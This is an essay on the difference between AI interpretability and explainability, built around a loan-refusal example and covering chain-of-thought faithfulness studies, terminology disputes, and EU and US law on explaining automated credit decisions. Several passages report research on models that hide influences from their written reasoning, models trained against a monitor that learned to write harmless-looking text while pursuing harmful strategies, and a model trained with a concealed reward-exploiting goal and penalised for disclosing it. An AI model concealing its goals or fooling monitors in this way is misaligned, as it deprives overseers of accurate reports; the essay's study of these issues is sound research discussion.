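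One opposing view they discuss is that an explanation can be useful even if the model didn't follow it. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justify it with textbook medicine, and that justification would still help a doctor check the diagnosis. This is a fair point about diagnoses and sums, where people can check the answer independently. Such an explanation is less helpful to the refused applicant, who is asking about the lender's system.

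### Omission or falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a text may leave out a hint because it is incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation has to omit something. In their own hint experiment, with three small models, at least 80% of the texts did not mention the hint. They then looked for signs that these texts had contributed to the answers anyway.

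In the simplest test, researchers replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had mattered. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. In another test, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning, then asked the question again without any chain of thought. For one model, forgetting at least one of the steps changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

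Their most informative method separates two routes by which a hint can act. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(prompt with hint, original text) − p(prompt without hint, original text)

indirect effect = p(prompt without hint, text written under the hint) − p(prompt without hint, original text)

Suppose p is normally 10%. If p rises to 30% when we add the hint to the prompt but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it, the direct effect is 20 points. If p rises to 50% when we remove the hint but insert the reasoning the model wrote with it, the indirect effect is 40 points. Most of the hint's influence would then pass through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions the hint.

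With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on every task. So the texts influenced the answers and weren't just added to decisions the models had already made. Results for other hints and larger models were more mixed. When the hint was in attached data, the direct effect was generally larger in the small models, and for one larger model the text made the hinted answer less likely.

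But a text that affects the decision can still mislead its reader if it omits something the reader wants to know. Suppose the application includes a note saying that the branch manager favours a refusal. The lender's model writes a paragraph about the applicant's debts, which makes a refusal more likely. Without the note, the model would have written a different paragraph and approved the loan. The applicant reads the paragraph and pays off the debts, but doesn't learn that the manager's preference affected the decision.

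Zaman and Srivastava also ran the models many times and counted how often at least one of several texts mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint and 16 attempts, one model reached almost 90%, which they take as a sign that single texts are incomplete. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if each text had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). The lender would send the applicant only one text, which would still have just a 10% chance of mentioning the hint.

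They reply to a similar worry by pointing out that the rate hardly rose for the other hints, whereas more attempts should have raised it if mentions were a matter of luck. But if each text had a 0.1% chance of containing a mention, 16 attempts would raise the rate only to about 1.6%, so the rate could also have stayed nearly flat because it started very low.

They also acknowledge a weakness in the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the texts that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the texts it picked out actually mentioned it. They repeated two of the tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, and the results still supported their conclusions. The detector's errors are a good reason to compare a model's judgements with people's before relying on them.

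### A scratchpad that people can read

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that developers may not need a complete explanation to know whether a model is cheating. It suggests thinking of a chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model with long or complicated tasks, not as a story about its reasoning. If a task is too hard to do without the scratchpad, what the model writes there should reveal a good deal about how it did the task.

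METR tested this with clues of varying difficulty. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that when a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that it was using one. This fits the addition case, where Claude can do 36 + 59 without writing anything down, so its explanation doesn't have to match the computation. Likewise, a model needs no written work to use a hint that gives away the answer, and it may well need none to refuse a loan on the basis of three numbers.

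*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) also recommends monitoring chains of thought alongside other safety methods, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. Training can destroy that opportunity. In an experiment cited by Barez and colleagues, Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor, and the models learned to write harmless-looking text while still carrying out harmful strategies. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

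### Asking a model about its internal states

Models can also answer questions about themselves, and people can check some of these answers without looking inside the model. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. People can test such a prediction by asking the model the question. But a model's success at these predictions is weak evidence that it can report how it reaches an answer, as the addition case shows.

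Researchers can also train a model not to report something. Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden goal of scoring well by exploiting known biases in the automatic systems that rate language models during training. One supposed bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They also penalised the model during training for mentioning these biases, so it did not disclose them when asked.

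Lindsey and colleagues traced this model and found a feature for the biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 cases when they presented the same text outside a conversation. When they suppressed features related to the biases, the probability that the model would start a verse about its own poem fell from about 48% to 12%. The researchers learned something that was missing from the model's own answers, but they already knew what the hidden goal was, so this was easier than finding an unknown one.

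Some researchers train language models to describe a network's internal activity in words. These descriptions are a different kind of evidence from the labels in the tracing of Claude, which people chose themselves after looking at examples. If the lender's engineer reads a generated description saying that a pattern "represents a missed payment", they can understand it but still need a reason to believe it, because it comes from a second model that nobody fully understands.

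The engineer could test the program on networks like the one with the hidden goal, where somebody already knows the right answer. That answer should be impossible to guess from the prompt, because otherwise the program might write whatever seems likely without using the internal activity. Or the engineer could change the pattern and see what happens.

Lindsey and colleagues did this with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. An engineer who got the description "Texas" from a program could confirm it the same way, and would by then understand a small part of the model themselves.

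### What has to come first?

A language model can state a true reason for its decision before anyone understands the model. If the stated reason is only that the missed payment changed the decision, the clerk's rerun is enough to confirm it.

The case is different when the model describes its own process. Claude's account of carrying the 1 predicts the right answer to every addition, so checking its sums could not have shown that the account was inaccurate. Lindsey and colleagues had to work out what some of the model's features do, which meant understanding the part of the model that the account was about, but not the whole model. So producing an account of the process doesn't require prior understanding, but confirming one directly does.

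Someone who believes that understanding must come first could object that an unconfirmed account isn't an explanation yet. Zhong comes close to this view, allowing an explanation to include causal claims only "when those claims are warranted". On that view, Claude's remark about preeclampsia became an explanation of its process only after the researchers had tested it. But suppressing the features only gave people more reason to believe the remark, which itself stayed the same. It seems more natural to say that the remark had been a correct explanation all along, at least in part, and that nobody could have known this before the test.

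People might eventually not need to check each account separately. Most people trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, because others have compared thermometers with known temperatures. If researchers traced thousands of decisions and a model's reports nearly always matched them, the lender could reasonably trust its report about the next applicant. So far, the results vary too much for that. In Young's experiment, the share of texts that mentioned the decisive hint ranged from about a third to nearly four fifths depending on the hint, and the applicant cannot know what kind of influence affected their own case.

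## Can the two notions be kept apart in practice?

Whether Claude's remark about preeclampsia explained its answer before anyone had tested it depends partly on what "explain" means. Researchers don't use "interpretability" and "explainability" in fixed ways, which makes it hard for them to agree even on what they disagree about. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists 17 terms that researchers often use interchangeably, from "transparency" to "sensemaking". It also identifies circular definitions, such as calling something explainable when people can interpret it. Merriam-Webster doesn't separate the two ideas either, since it defines "interpret" partly as explaining the meaning of something.

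### Three positions on how the terms relate

Besides the two camps described at the start, Zhong finds a third group of researchers who use the two words interchangeably. Of the first two camps, one makes interpretability a prerequisite for explainability and the other supposedly reverses the relation, but both hold that every explainable model is interpretable. They disagree only about whether every interpretable model is explainable, that is, whether understanding a model is sufficient for explaining it. Neither view is consistent with the case of the clerk, who explains a decision of a network that nobody understands, unless "interpretable" describes the clerk's letter instead of the network.

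Zhong cites only Gilpin and colleagues for the reversed position, and they do apply the word to descriptions. Lipton, Rudin, and Montavon and colleagues supposedly hold that a model must be understood before its decisions can be explained. But Montavon and colleagues require only that an explanation use terms people can understand, and Lipton points out that people explain their decisions without anyone inspecting their brains.

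Reviewers disagree about which works distinguish interpretability from explainability. Zhong lists a well-known 2020 survey by Arrieta and colleagues among the works that use the terms interchangeably. According to Sokol and Flach, the same survey defines interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model that lets people make sense of it, and explainability as an active characteristic that involves taking steps to clarify the model for an audience. Zhong chose the literature for its relevance to the framework and says that it can't be used to tell how common any position is.

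People still confuse the two notions. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, say that no universally applicable definition of explainable systems exists, and propose one. They start from Arrieta and colleagues' terms and extend them to software in general. They define interpretability as a system's ability to provide meaning in terms that people can understand, and explainability as its ability to provide information that helps people understand it. It is hard to think of a system that would have only one of these abilities.

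Leue and colleagues also compare four earlier definitions of an explanation. One, from Bersani and colleagues, defines it as information that makes something interpretable to a group of people, so interpretability is the result of explanation. Leue and colleagues' own definition requires only that the information contribute to someone's understanding, in a given context and for a given goal. They also allow one system to explain another, which covers a clerk's program that reruns the lender's network.

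### Asking people who do the work

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining systems that process text, out of 94 they had contacted. Ten of the 15 were from industry and five from universities.

Ten of the 15 said that explainability concerns a model's output, whatever happens inside the model. Ten also said that interpretability concerns the model itself, including its inner workings. By these definitions, the clerk who reruns the lender's network is working on explainability, while an engineer who traces the weights is working on interpretability. However, seven thought the terms were interchangeable.

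Ten of the 15 interviewees tied explainability to outputs and seven considered the words interchangeable, so at least two did both. The two groups of ten need to share only five members, so as few as a third of the interviewees may have given both halves of the distinction.

Fifteen interviews are enough to show that both usages exist among people in the field, but not how common each one is. Even in a random sample, ten out of 15 would be compatible with a true share of about 40% to 85%, and this sample wasn't random. Dhaini and colleagues found people through earlier contacts, referrals and searches on sites such as LinkedIn. They warn against applying the results to other areas of AI. They also asked participants to define and differentiate the two terms, and sent the questions in advance, which may have led some people to produce a distinction they don't normally make.

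The interviewees' practices may be more informative than their definitions. All 15 had used methods such as LIME or SHAP, which don't require anyone to understand a model's internals. Eleven said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals, but this doesn't show that they lacked an understanding of the model. Their complaints included slow computation, poorly maintained software and the lack of any agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

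Dhaini and colleagues report the distinction, but for the rest of the paper they use "explainability" for both notions to keep the presentation simple.

### A report that swaps the words

A report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would confuse an engineer who used the terms as most of the interviewees did. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) uses "explanation" for a description of the mechanism that produced an output, and "interpretation" for what the output means to someone who has to act on it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer has detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

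Broniatowski bases this on fuzzy-trace theory, a theory from psychology. According to the theory, people form both a detailed representation of what they see and a "gist", a simple representation of what matters about it, and they prefer to make decisions using the gist.

In the report's main example, which is similar to the loan case, an algorithm recommends rejecting an applicant for a rental home. To explain the recommendation, an analyst would say that the algorithm uses logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The analyst would then list the weights, put in the applicant's data and show that the probability of success falls below the threshold. To interpret the recommendation, someone would say that the applicant seems risky because they have no rental history. The applicant can understand this without knowing any machine learning, and it tells them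 what to do about the problem.

Four ways of using the words therefore give four different descriptions of the lender's network:

| Whose usage | A full account of the weights | "The missed payment made the difference" |
|---|---|---|
| Most of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees | Interpretability | Explainability |
| Broniatowski | Explanation | Interpretation |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Interpretation | Interpretation |
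| Erasmus and colleagues | Explanation | Interpretation, which is also an explanation |

"Interpretability comes before explainability" would mean something different in each row. An interviewee could mean that engineers should study the weights before anyone writes to the applicant. In Broniatowski's terms, it would mean that people should decide what a refusal means before finding out how it came about, and hardly anybody recommends that.

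Broniatowski thinks that people form both kinds of representation at the same time, in which case neither comes first. But this claim is about what happens in people's minds when they see an output, and both representations could be wrong. A letting agent who sees that an algorithm has rejected an applicant with no rental history may conclude at once that the missing history was the reason. If the rejection was based on the applicant's income, the agent's interpretation would be clear but wrong. To find out, the agent would have to look at the weights or rerun the algorithm with a rental history added.

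The distinction is also hard to apply to the report's own example. "You were rejected because you have no rental history" looks like the interpretation, but Broniatowski gives almost the same sentence as an example of a causal explanation a person might offer. The practical advice is still sound, whichever label is used. Developers who need to repair a system want details of how it works, and most other people want to know what the result means for them.

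### Models that people can read but not understand

Another way to keep the notions apart is to use "interpretable" for models that people can inspect directly and "explainable" for opaque models with a separate method attached. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that this line is blurred too. ("Ante-hoc" interpretability is the kind that designers build into a model, as opposed to post-hoc explanation.)

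One example is a very large decision tree. A lender's tree might have 2,000 end points, called leaves, each marked "approve" or "refuse". Anyone can open the file and read any branch, but no one can take in the whole tree. A program can find the leaf an applicant reached and compare it with the one next to it. If the two leaves differ only in their last condition, with refusal for debt ratios above 25% and approval otherwise, the program can report that the applicant would have got the loan with a debt ratio of 25%.

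This explanation is post-hoc in the sense that a separate program produced it after training. But the program read the explanation directly from the model, so it is as accurate as anything an engineer could have read there. The clerk could have found the same sentence by rerunning the tree. Sokol and Vogt therefore suggest asking where the information in an explanation comes from, for example the model itself or a simpler substitute like the one LIME fits. They also ask how much of the model's structure contributed to the explanation. The program that compares leaves uses a great deal of that structure, while the clerk uses very little.

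Sokol and Vogt call transparency "necessary but insufficient" for comprehensibility in their subtitle. The large tree is good evidence that it is insufficient, and so is Bell and colleagues' finding, which they cite, that people misread even small trees. Transparency is necessary for understanding how a model operates, but not for every explanation of a decision. Sokol and Vogt accept this when they say that counterfactuals generated without access to a model's internals can be truthful about its predictions.

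They also mention that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once but learn, with repeated exposure, to treat several things as one. A loan officer who found part of the tree baffling in her first week might read it easily after a year, so the same tree would have become more interpretable to her.

Sokol and Flach had already tried to define explainability in a way that allows for such differences:

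Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given". On this definition, explaining something means reaching an understanding of it by reasoning about what one can see of the model, given what one already knows. The loan formula shows why background knowledge matters. It takes income in units of $10,000 and gives it a weight of 4, while the debt ratio has a weight of 0.5. If the formula took income in dollars, the income weight would be 0.0004 and every decision would stay the same. Someone who can see the whole model but doesn't know the units might misread the weights and conclude that income matters eight times as much as the debt ratio.

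The applicant doesn't have to do the reasoning themselves. They might for a small tree, but for a tree with 2,000 leaves they would rely on the program that compares neighbouring leaves. Sokol and Flach allow insights into black boxes, so the applicant may also have only a limited view of the model, and the clerk's rerun would count.

On this definition, making sense of the evidence is part of explaining, so interpretation comes neither before explanation nor after it. Sokol and Flach also criticise definitions that, like those of most of the interviewees, assign one word to models and the other to predictions, because this only labels things. The criticism is a little unfair, since labels can stop people from misunderstanding each other, but Sokol and Flach are right that labels don't show whether one thing depends on the other.

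Their own definition also conflicts with how people talk about explanations. If explainability always ends in understanding, no one can say that a lender gave an applicant a perfectly good explanation that the applicant failed to understand. Yet people do say this kind of thing, and teachers often do.

### Using each to make up for the other's faults

Leblanc wants people to combine interpretable models with explanations but still keeps the two notions apart. Leblanc defines interpretability as how well someone can understand a model just by looking at it, and explainability as the methods that present information which looking doesn't reveal. Leblanc adds that researchers often write "interpretability" when they mean explainability in this sense, but not the other way round. Each has faults that Leblanc claims the other reduces.

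Explanations can raise more questions than they answer. In an example that Leblanc takes from Rudin, an estate agent says that a house's price depends on the roof and the backyard but doesn't say how. Similarly, the earlier attribution, which credited half the decision to the missed payment and half to the debt, leaves open how the two factors combine. If the lender used an interpretable model, such as a short, readable rule, the applicant could answer that question by checking whether the rule joins them with "and" or "or".

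On the other hand, understanding a model doesn't guarantee the things people want understanding for, such as fairness. Suppose the lender's formula doesn't mention ethnicity. Reading it shows exactly how the lender uses income and missed payments, but these may be related to ethnicity in ways the formula doesn't reveal. To find out, the lender has to apply the formula to real applicants and compare the refusal rates of different groups. Leblanc counts such measurements as explainability.

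The advice is good, but it uses "explainability" very broadly. If the lender finds that it refuses 30% of one group and 15% of another, it has learned something important, but it hasn't explained anyone's refusal. Most people would call this an audit. If "explainability" covers everything people can learn by running a model, it is easy to keep apart from interpretability, but only because the term no longer has much to do with explaining.

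Leblanc cites some evidence that the combination helps. Methods that rank features by importance often produce conflicting rankings, and in a 2023 study, Markus and colleagues found that the rankings conflict less when a model has fewer features. Leblanc says this may be a first step towards showing that simpler models lead to fewer misunderstandings, and calls for experiments to test the rest.

### Should researchers give up the word?

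If researchers can't agree on what interpretability is, they might do better without the concept. The philosopher Krishnan partly agrees with this view, as Beisbart and Räz (2022) report in *Philosophy of science at sea*. People often define an interpretable system as one that humans can understand, but this is of little use until someone says what understanding is. Krishnan wants researchers to work directly on goals such as fairness.

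This approach is quite attractive in the loan case, because nobody has to decide first whether the network is interpretable. Someone who worries that the lender discriminates can compare refusal rates across groups. Someone who wonders whether the network would work in another country can test it on applicants there. A customer who thinks the lender made a mistake can ask to see their payment record.

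*EIS II*, a forum post that cites Krishnan, similarly argues against treating interpretability as separate from other tools. It can be as useful to know that a model keeps nearly all of its performance after losing 90% of its weights, or that its training data has a bias the model has probably picked up, as to know that a particular circuit is responsible for some behaviour.

Beisbart and Räz also describe an argument by Sullivan that seems to support Krishnan's case. Sullivan discusses a neural network that identifies melanoma, a skin cancer. She argues that scientists can learn about melanoma from the network without understanding the network well, as long as they have good evidence of how it relates to the disease. If she is right, gaining scientific understanding, one common reason for wanting interpretability, doesn't always require an interpretable model.

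Erasmus and colleagues take the opposite approach and give "interpretability" a precise meaning, in which people interpret explanations, not models. Beisbart and Räz find this rather arbitrary. Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which would be strange if all networks already were. Researchers who want interpretability usually don't have an explanation they would like to simplify, because they want to understand the model and its behaviour.

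Beisbart and Räz prefer to treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing and define both in terms of understanding. They mean understanding of a whole subject, which enables people to answer many kinds of question, not only "why" questions. This would settle the dispute over terminology, which they say isn't what matters. But the applicant's understanding of a refusal would still differ from an engineer's understanding of the network, and someone would have to say which one a lender needs. Räz later sorted kinds of interpretability by what people want to explain and what they use to explain it, so merging the two terms didn't remove the need for distinctions.

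One of their two replies to Krishnan is that interpretability may be valuable for its own sake. They don't press this very hard, having just conceded that people usually seek to understand only things they find worth studying. It is hard to see why a lender's credit model would be one of those things.

The other reply is better. They suggest that interpretability, like money, may be useful for many different ends. A lender can compare refusal rates without understanding its network, but only if it thinks to do so. If its engineers know how the network works, they are better able to answer complaints that nobody anticipated. The analogy also suggests a limit, since people can have money and still not get what they want. Leblanc similarly holds that interpretability gives people clarity but not a guarantee.

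### Separating acts instead of systems

The attempts so far apply the two words to systems, models or outputs. Zhong applies them to what people do. He borrows two terms from the study of how organisations share knowledge: "sense-reading", which is working out what information means, and "sense-giving", which is conveying a meaning to somebody else. Interpreting is sense-reading and explaining is sense-giving. Zhong calls the resulting picture the Interpret/Explain Schema. In the loan case it has three steps:

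1. The clerk interprets the evidence. The network returned −5 for the applicant and +5 when the clerk removed the missed payment, and the clerk concludes that the missed payment made the difference.
2. The clerk explains the refusal by choosing what to include and writing the letter.
3. The applicant interprets the letter, using whatever they already know and believe about loans and about their own payments.

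Interpretation comes both before and after the explanation. Researchers who put understanding first are mostly describing the clerk's situation, though many of them would demand much more than a rerun. Erasmus and colleagues are closer to describing the applicant's, in which someone already has an explanation and needs to make sense of it. Both orders can be right because they concern different people at different times.

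The process can also repeat. Suppose the applicant replies that they have never missed a payment, and the clerk finds from the file that the "missed" payment was only a day late. The applicant's interpretation of the first letter has raised a new question, which the clerk has to investigate before writing a second one. After a few rounds of this, it makes little sense to ask whether interpretation or explanation came first.

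For the clerk's main claim, the record that Zhong wants people to keep of the evidence behind an explanation might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With no missed payment, the applicant would have scored +5 |
| Source | The network that the lender used on the day of the decision |
| Operation | The clerk reran the network with missed payments set to 0 |
| Earlier claims it relies on | The original score was −5 |
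| Scope | This applicant only |
| Assumptions | Income and debt ratio stay the same |
| Limitations | Does not show how the network reached either score |

The clerk who writes the letter may choose among recorded claims and reword them, but may not add new ones. If the clerk wrote that the network had weighed the applicant's debts against their income, nothing in the record would support the claim. Zhong's rule is to mark such a gap as unresolved rather than quietly fill it.

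Dividing the work this way handles the large decision tree fairly well, and we don't have to decide whether the explanation is ante-hoc or post-hoc. Reading the applicant's leaf is interpreting the model, searching for a neighbouring leaf with a different decision is additional analysis, and running the tree to confirm the result is interpreting its output. Zhong describes EECE, an existing method for random forests, in almost exactly these terms.

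The schema gives the understanding-first claim only limited support. Zhong defines a model's interpretability relative to a question, as how well someone can understand the structures or mechanisms the question is about. The applicant's question may not be about any structures or mechanisms. Zhong notes that LIME requires no evidence from inside the model, and neither does the clerk's rerun. The clerk has to interpret something before writing an honest letter, but it may be just two scores.

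It also isn't clear that people can reliably tell the acts apart. No one else checked how Zhong applied the categories to his three test cases, and he says a proper test would need at least two people working independently on unfamiliar methods. Some cases look difficult. For example, the clerk's decision to mention the missed payment and leave out the income is part of giving the account, but it also depends on a judgement about what the evidence means and what the applicant already knows.

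Automatic letters are harder still. Suppose a program reruns the network for every refused applicant, finds a change that would have led to approval and sends the letter without any employee reading it. As Zhong points out, running a program is not the same as a person making sense of something, so nobody has interpreted the evidence in this case. The program's engineers did interpret in advance what a change in the network's output would show, but the applicant may be the first person to make sense of why the lender refused this loan.

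## Does the law require an understood model or an understandable explanation?

A lender that uses a program to refuse applicants and send the refusal letters still has legal duties to those applicants. In the European Union these duties come from data protection law and the AI Act, and in the United States from credit law. The laws require explanations that people can understand or act on, but none explicitly requires anyone to understand how the model works first. The explanations must also be true, and a lender that doesn't understand its own network may have trouble ensuring that they are.

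### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has special rules for decisions that computers make alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions such a right only in its non-binding preamble, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2016 that the right didn't exist.

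The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided that it does. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

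An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not told CK enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already met its obligation, although the company had told her nothing more. CK went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to determine what the company had to tell her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

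The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required so much. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice answered that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The company can't excuse itself by saying that its calculations are complicated.

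The Court's main argument was that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to effectively exercise their GDPR rights to express their view of it and contest it. The Court also compared translations of "meaningful". Some mean useful or relevant, others mean important, and the English and German words can also mean easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

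This gives the comprehensibility claim legal force. If the lender sent the refused applicant every weight in its network, Erasmus and colleagues would say that it had explained the refusal. The Court didn't rule this out, since it said only that such a list isn't a *sufficiently* intelligible explanation. But the applicant would be entitled to a more intelligible one.

### What a European lender must tell the applicant

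According to the judgment, applicants must be able to understand which of their personal data the lender used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the lender used those data. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that its network used their income, missed payments and debt ratio. The network receives all three numbers, but income and debt ratio don't affect its output. The lender has listed the inputs correctly but misled the applicant about what affected the decision. It could find out which inputs affect the output by rerunning the network on a range of applicants.

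The Court of Justice said that a national court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The clerk's letter about the missed payment does this. Strictly, the Court said only that such a statement is clear enough, not that it is complete. Elsewhere it refers to a right to an explanation of how "the mechanism involved" functions, which a counterfactual explanation doesn't provide.

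A national court might therefore ask for more than the clerk's letter, but probably not for an account of what the network's weights have learned. The judgment relies on official guidelines under which companies should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria for a decision, but needn't disclose the full algorithm. The lender could explain that a program trained on past customers' records estimates whether new customers will repay, and that the missed payment decided this case. Its staff could establish both facts without knowing how the network works inside.

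If the lender thinks part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which will weigh the lender's interests against the applicant's. An official may therefore see a formula that the applicant never sees. Austria had a law that generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed in each case. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade association to make its members aware of the ruling.

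French law requires more disclosure of how algorithms work, but only for decisions by public bodies. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, citizens can ask for the parameters an algorithm applied to their case, with their weights where appropriate, and for the operations it carried out. If a public lender used the loan formula, the answer would be short and useful, but if it used a neural network, the answer could be a list of weights that nobody understands. A duty to disclose how a model works therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it.

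### Three articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, and SAIG names credit scoring as one of them in a timeline of the Act's deadlines. The Act distinguishes the provider, who supplies a system, from the deployer, who uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own network is both provider and deployer.

Article 13, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to make these systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers must be able to interpret the output, not the model. Loan officers might meet this standard if they know what a score of −5 means, how often such scores are wrong and for which applicants they are least reliable. Broniatowski uses "interpretation" in a similar way, for what a result means to someone who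 has to act on it. The article separately lists information that is "relevant to explain" the output and information for interpreting it. Providers must supply either kind only "where applicable".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight. The people who oversee a system should be able to understand its capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. This comes closer than anything in the GDPR to the claim that a model must be understood before its decisions can be explained, because it requires some understanding of the system itself. But someone can learn a system's limitations by testing it, as physicists do with their surrogate models. The article also covers only the supervision of a system and doesn't set out what anyone must know before explaining a decision to an applicant.

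Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, it isn't limited to fully automated decisions. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after looking at the network's score, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply, but Article 86 could.

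Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc before the Act's adoption argued that the provision could still be useful even if the GDPR already contained a right to an explanation. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for the provision. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) says that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which is the same purpose that the Court of Justice found in the GDPR.

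The EU postponed much of the Act in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For credit scoring, the dates are now as follows:

| Provision | Whom it helps | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | People who oversee the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | People affected by a decision | 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date |

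Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but it's unclear whether the applicant can use it yet. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. One could argue that being listed in Annex III is enough, or that no system is legally high-risk before then. Under the 2026 regulation, the Act also covers high-risk systems already in use before the rules start only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exempt a network that the lender uses now and doesn't significantly change, even from Article 86. The amendments don't affect the GDPR, so for now an applicant refused by a computer has a stronger case under the GDPR than under the Act.

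### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Lenders can't satisfy the regulation by citing only their internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. That rules out both "Your profile did not meet our standard" and "You scored −5 and needed 0".

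Lenders usually list up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high relative to credit limits. The refused applicant could receive a letter that lists only "missed payment". The quoted rule doesn't require the lender to describe how its model combined the applicant's data, or to say what would have led to approval. The duty is narrower than the European one in this respect, but it applies even when a computer didn't make the decision alone.

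The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2022), announced that lenders using complex algorithms must give "specific and accurate explanations," as other lenders must, and set out this requirement in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A law firm's note on JD Supra advised lenders to understand their models well enough to give accurate reasons, and added that buying a model from another company was no excuse. This advice resembles the claim that a model must be understood before its decisions can be explained, but it is practical guidance on compliance, not a rule of law.

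The sample forms in Regulation B contain a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that a lender with a complex model may not tick a reason on the list unless it accurately describes why the lender refused someone.

The CFPB's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the CFPB reasoned that guidance that went beyond the law was unlawful, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only if this was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance. Since the second reason covers guidance that states the law correctly, the withdrawal doesn't show that lenders with complex models are now exempt.

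The Act and Regulation B remained in place. The law firm Venable's note *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) suggests that companies record how their policies follow the law itself rather than the withdrawn guidance. It warns that state and federal enforcement and private lawsuits will continue, and that courts and state regulators may have adopted some of the CFPB's positions. A lender that told an applicant it couldn't give reasons because its network was too complex would still take a considerable legal risk.

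### Giving reasons and knowing that they are true

In simple cases, the lender could probably comply with both American and European law without understanding its network. In the letter, the clerk would give an American applicant a specific reason for the decision and tell a European applicant what would have changed the result.

Suppose instead that the network refuses anyone who has missed a payment *or* has a debt ratio over 25%, and the applicant has both problems. Neither change alone leads to approval, so a program that changes one entry at a time will produce no reasons for the letter, although there are two. An engineer who knew how the network combined the two facts would have programmed it to change both together. Testing every combination would also work with a few inputs, but not with hundreds.

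If the network refused only people with *both* problems, the American letter could be the same, since the missed payment and the debt would still be the principal reasons. A European applicant who learned how different data would have changed the result would know whether to fix both problems or just one.

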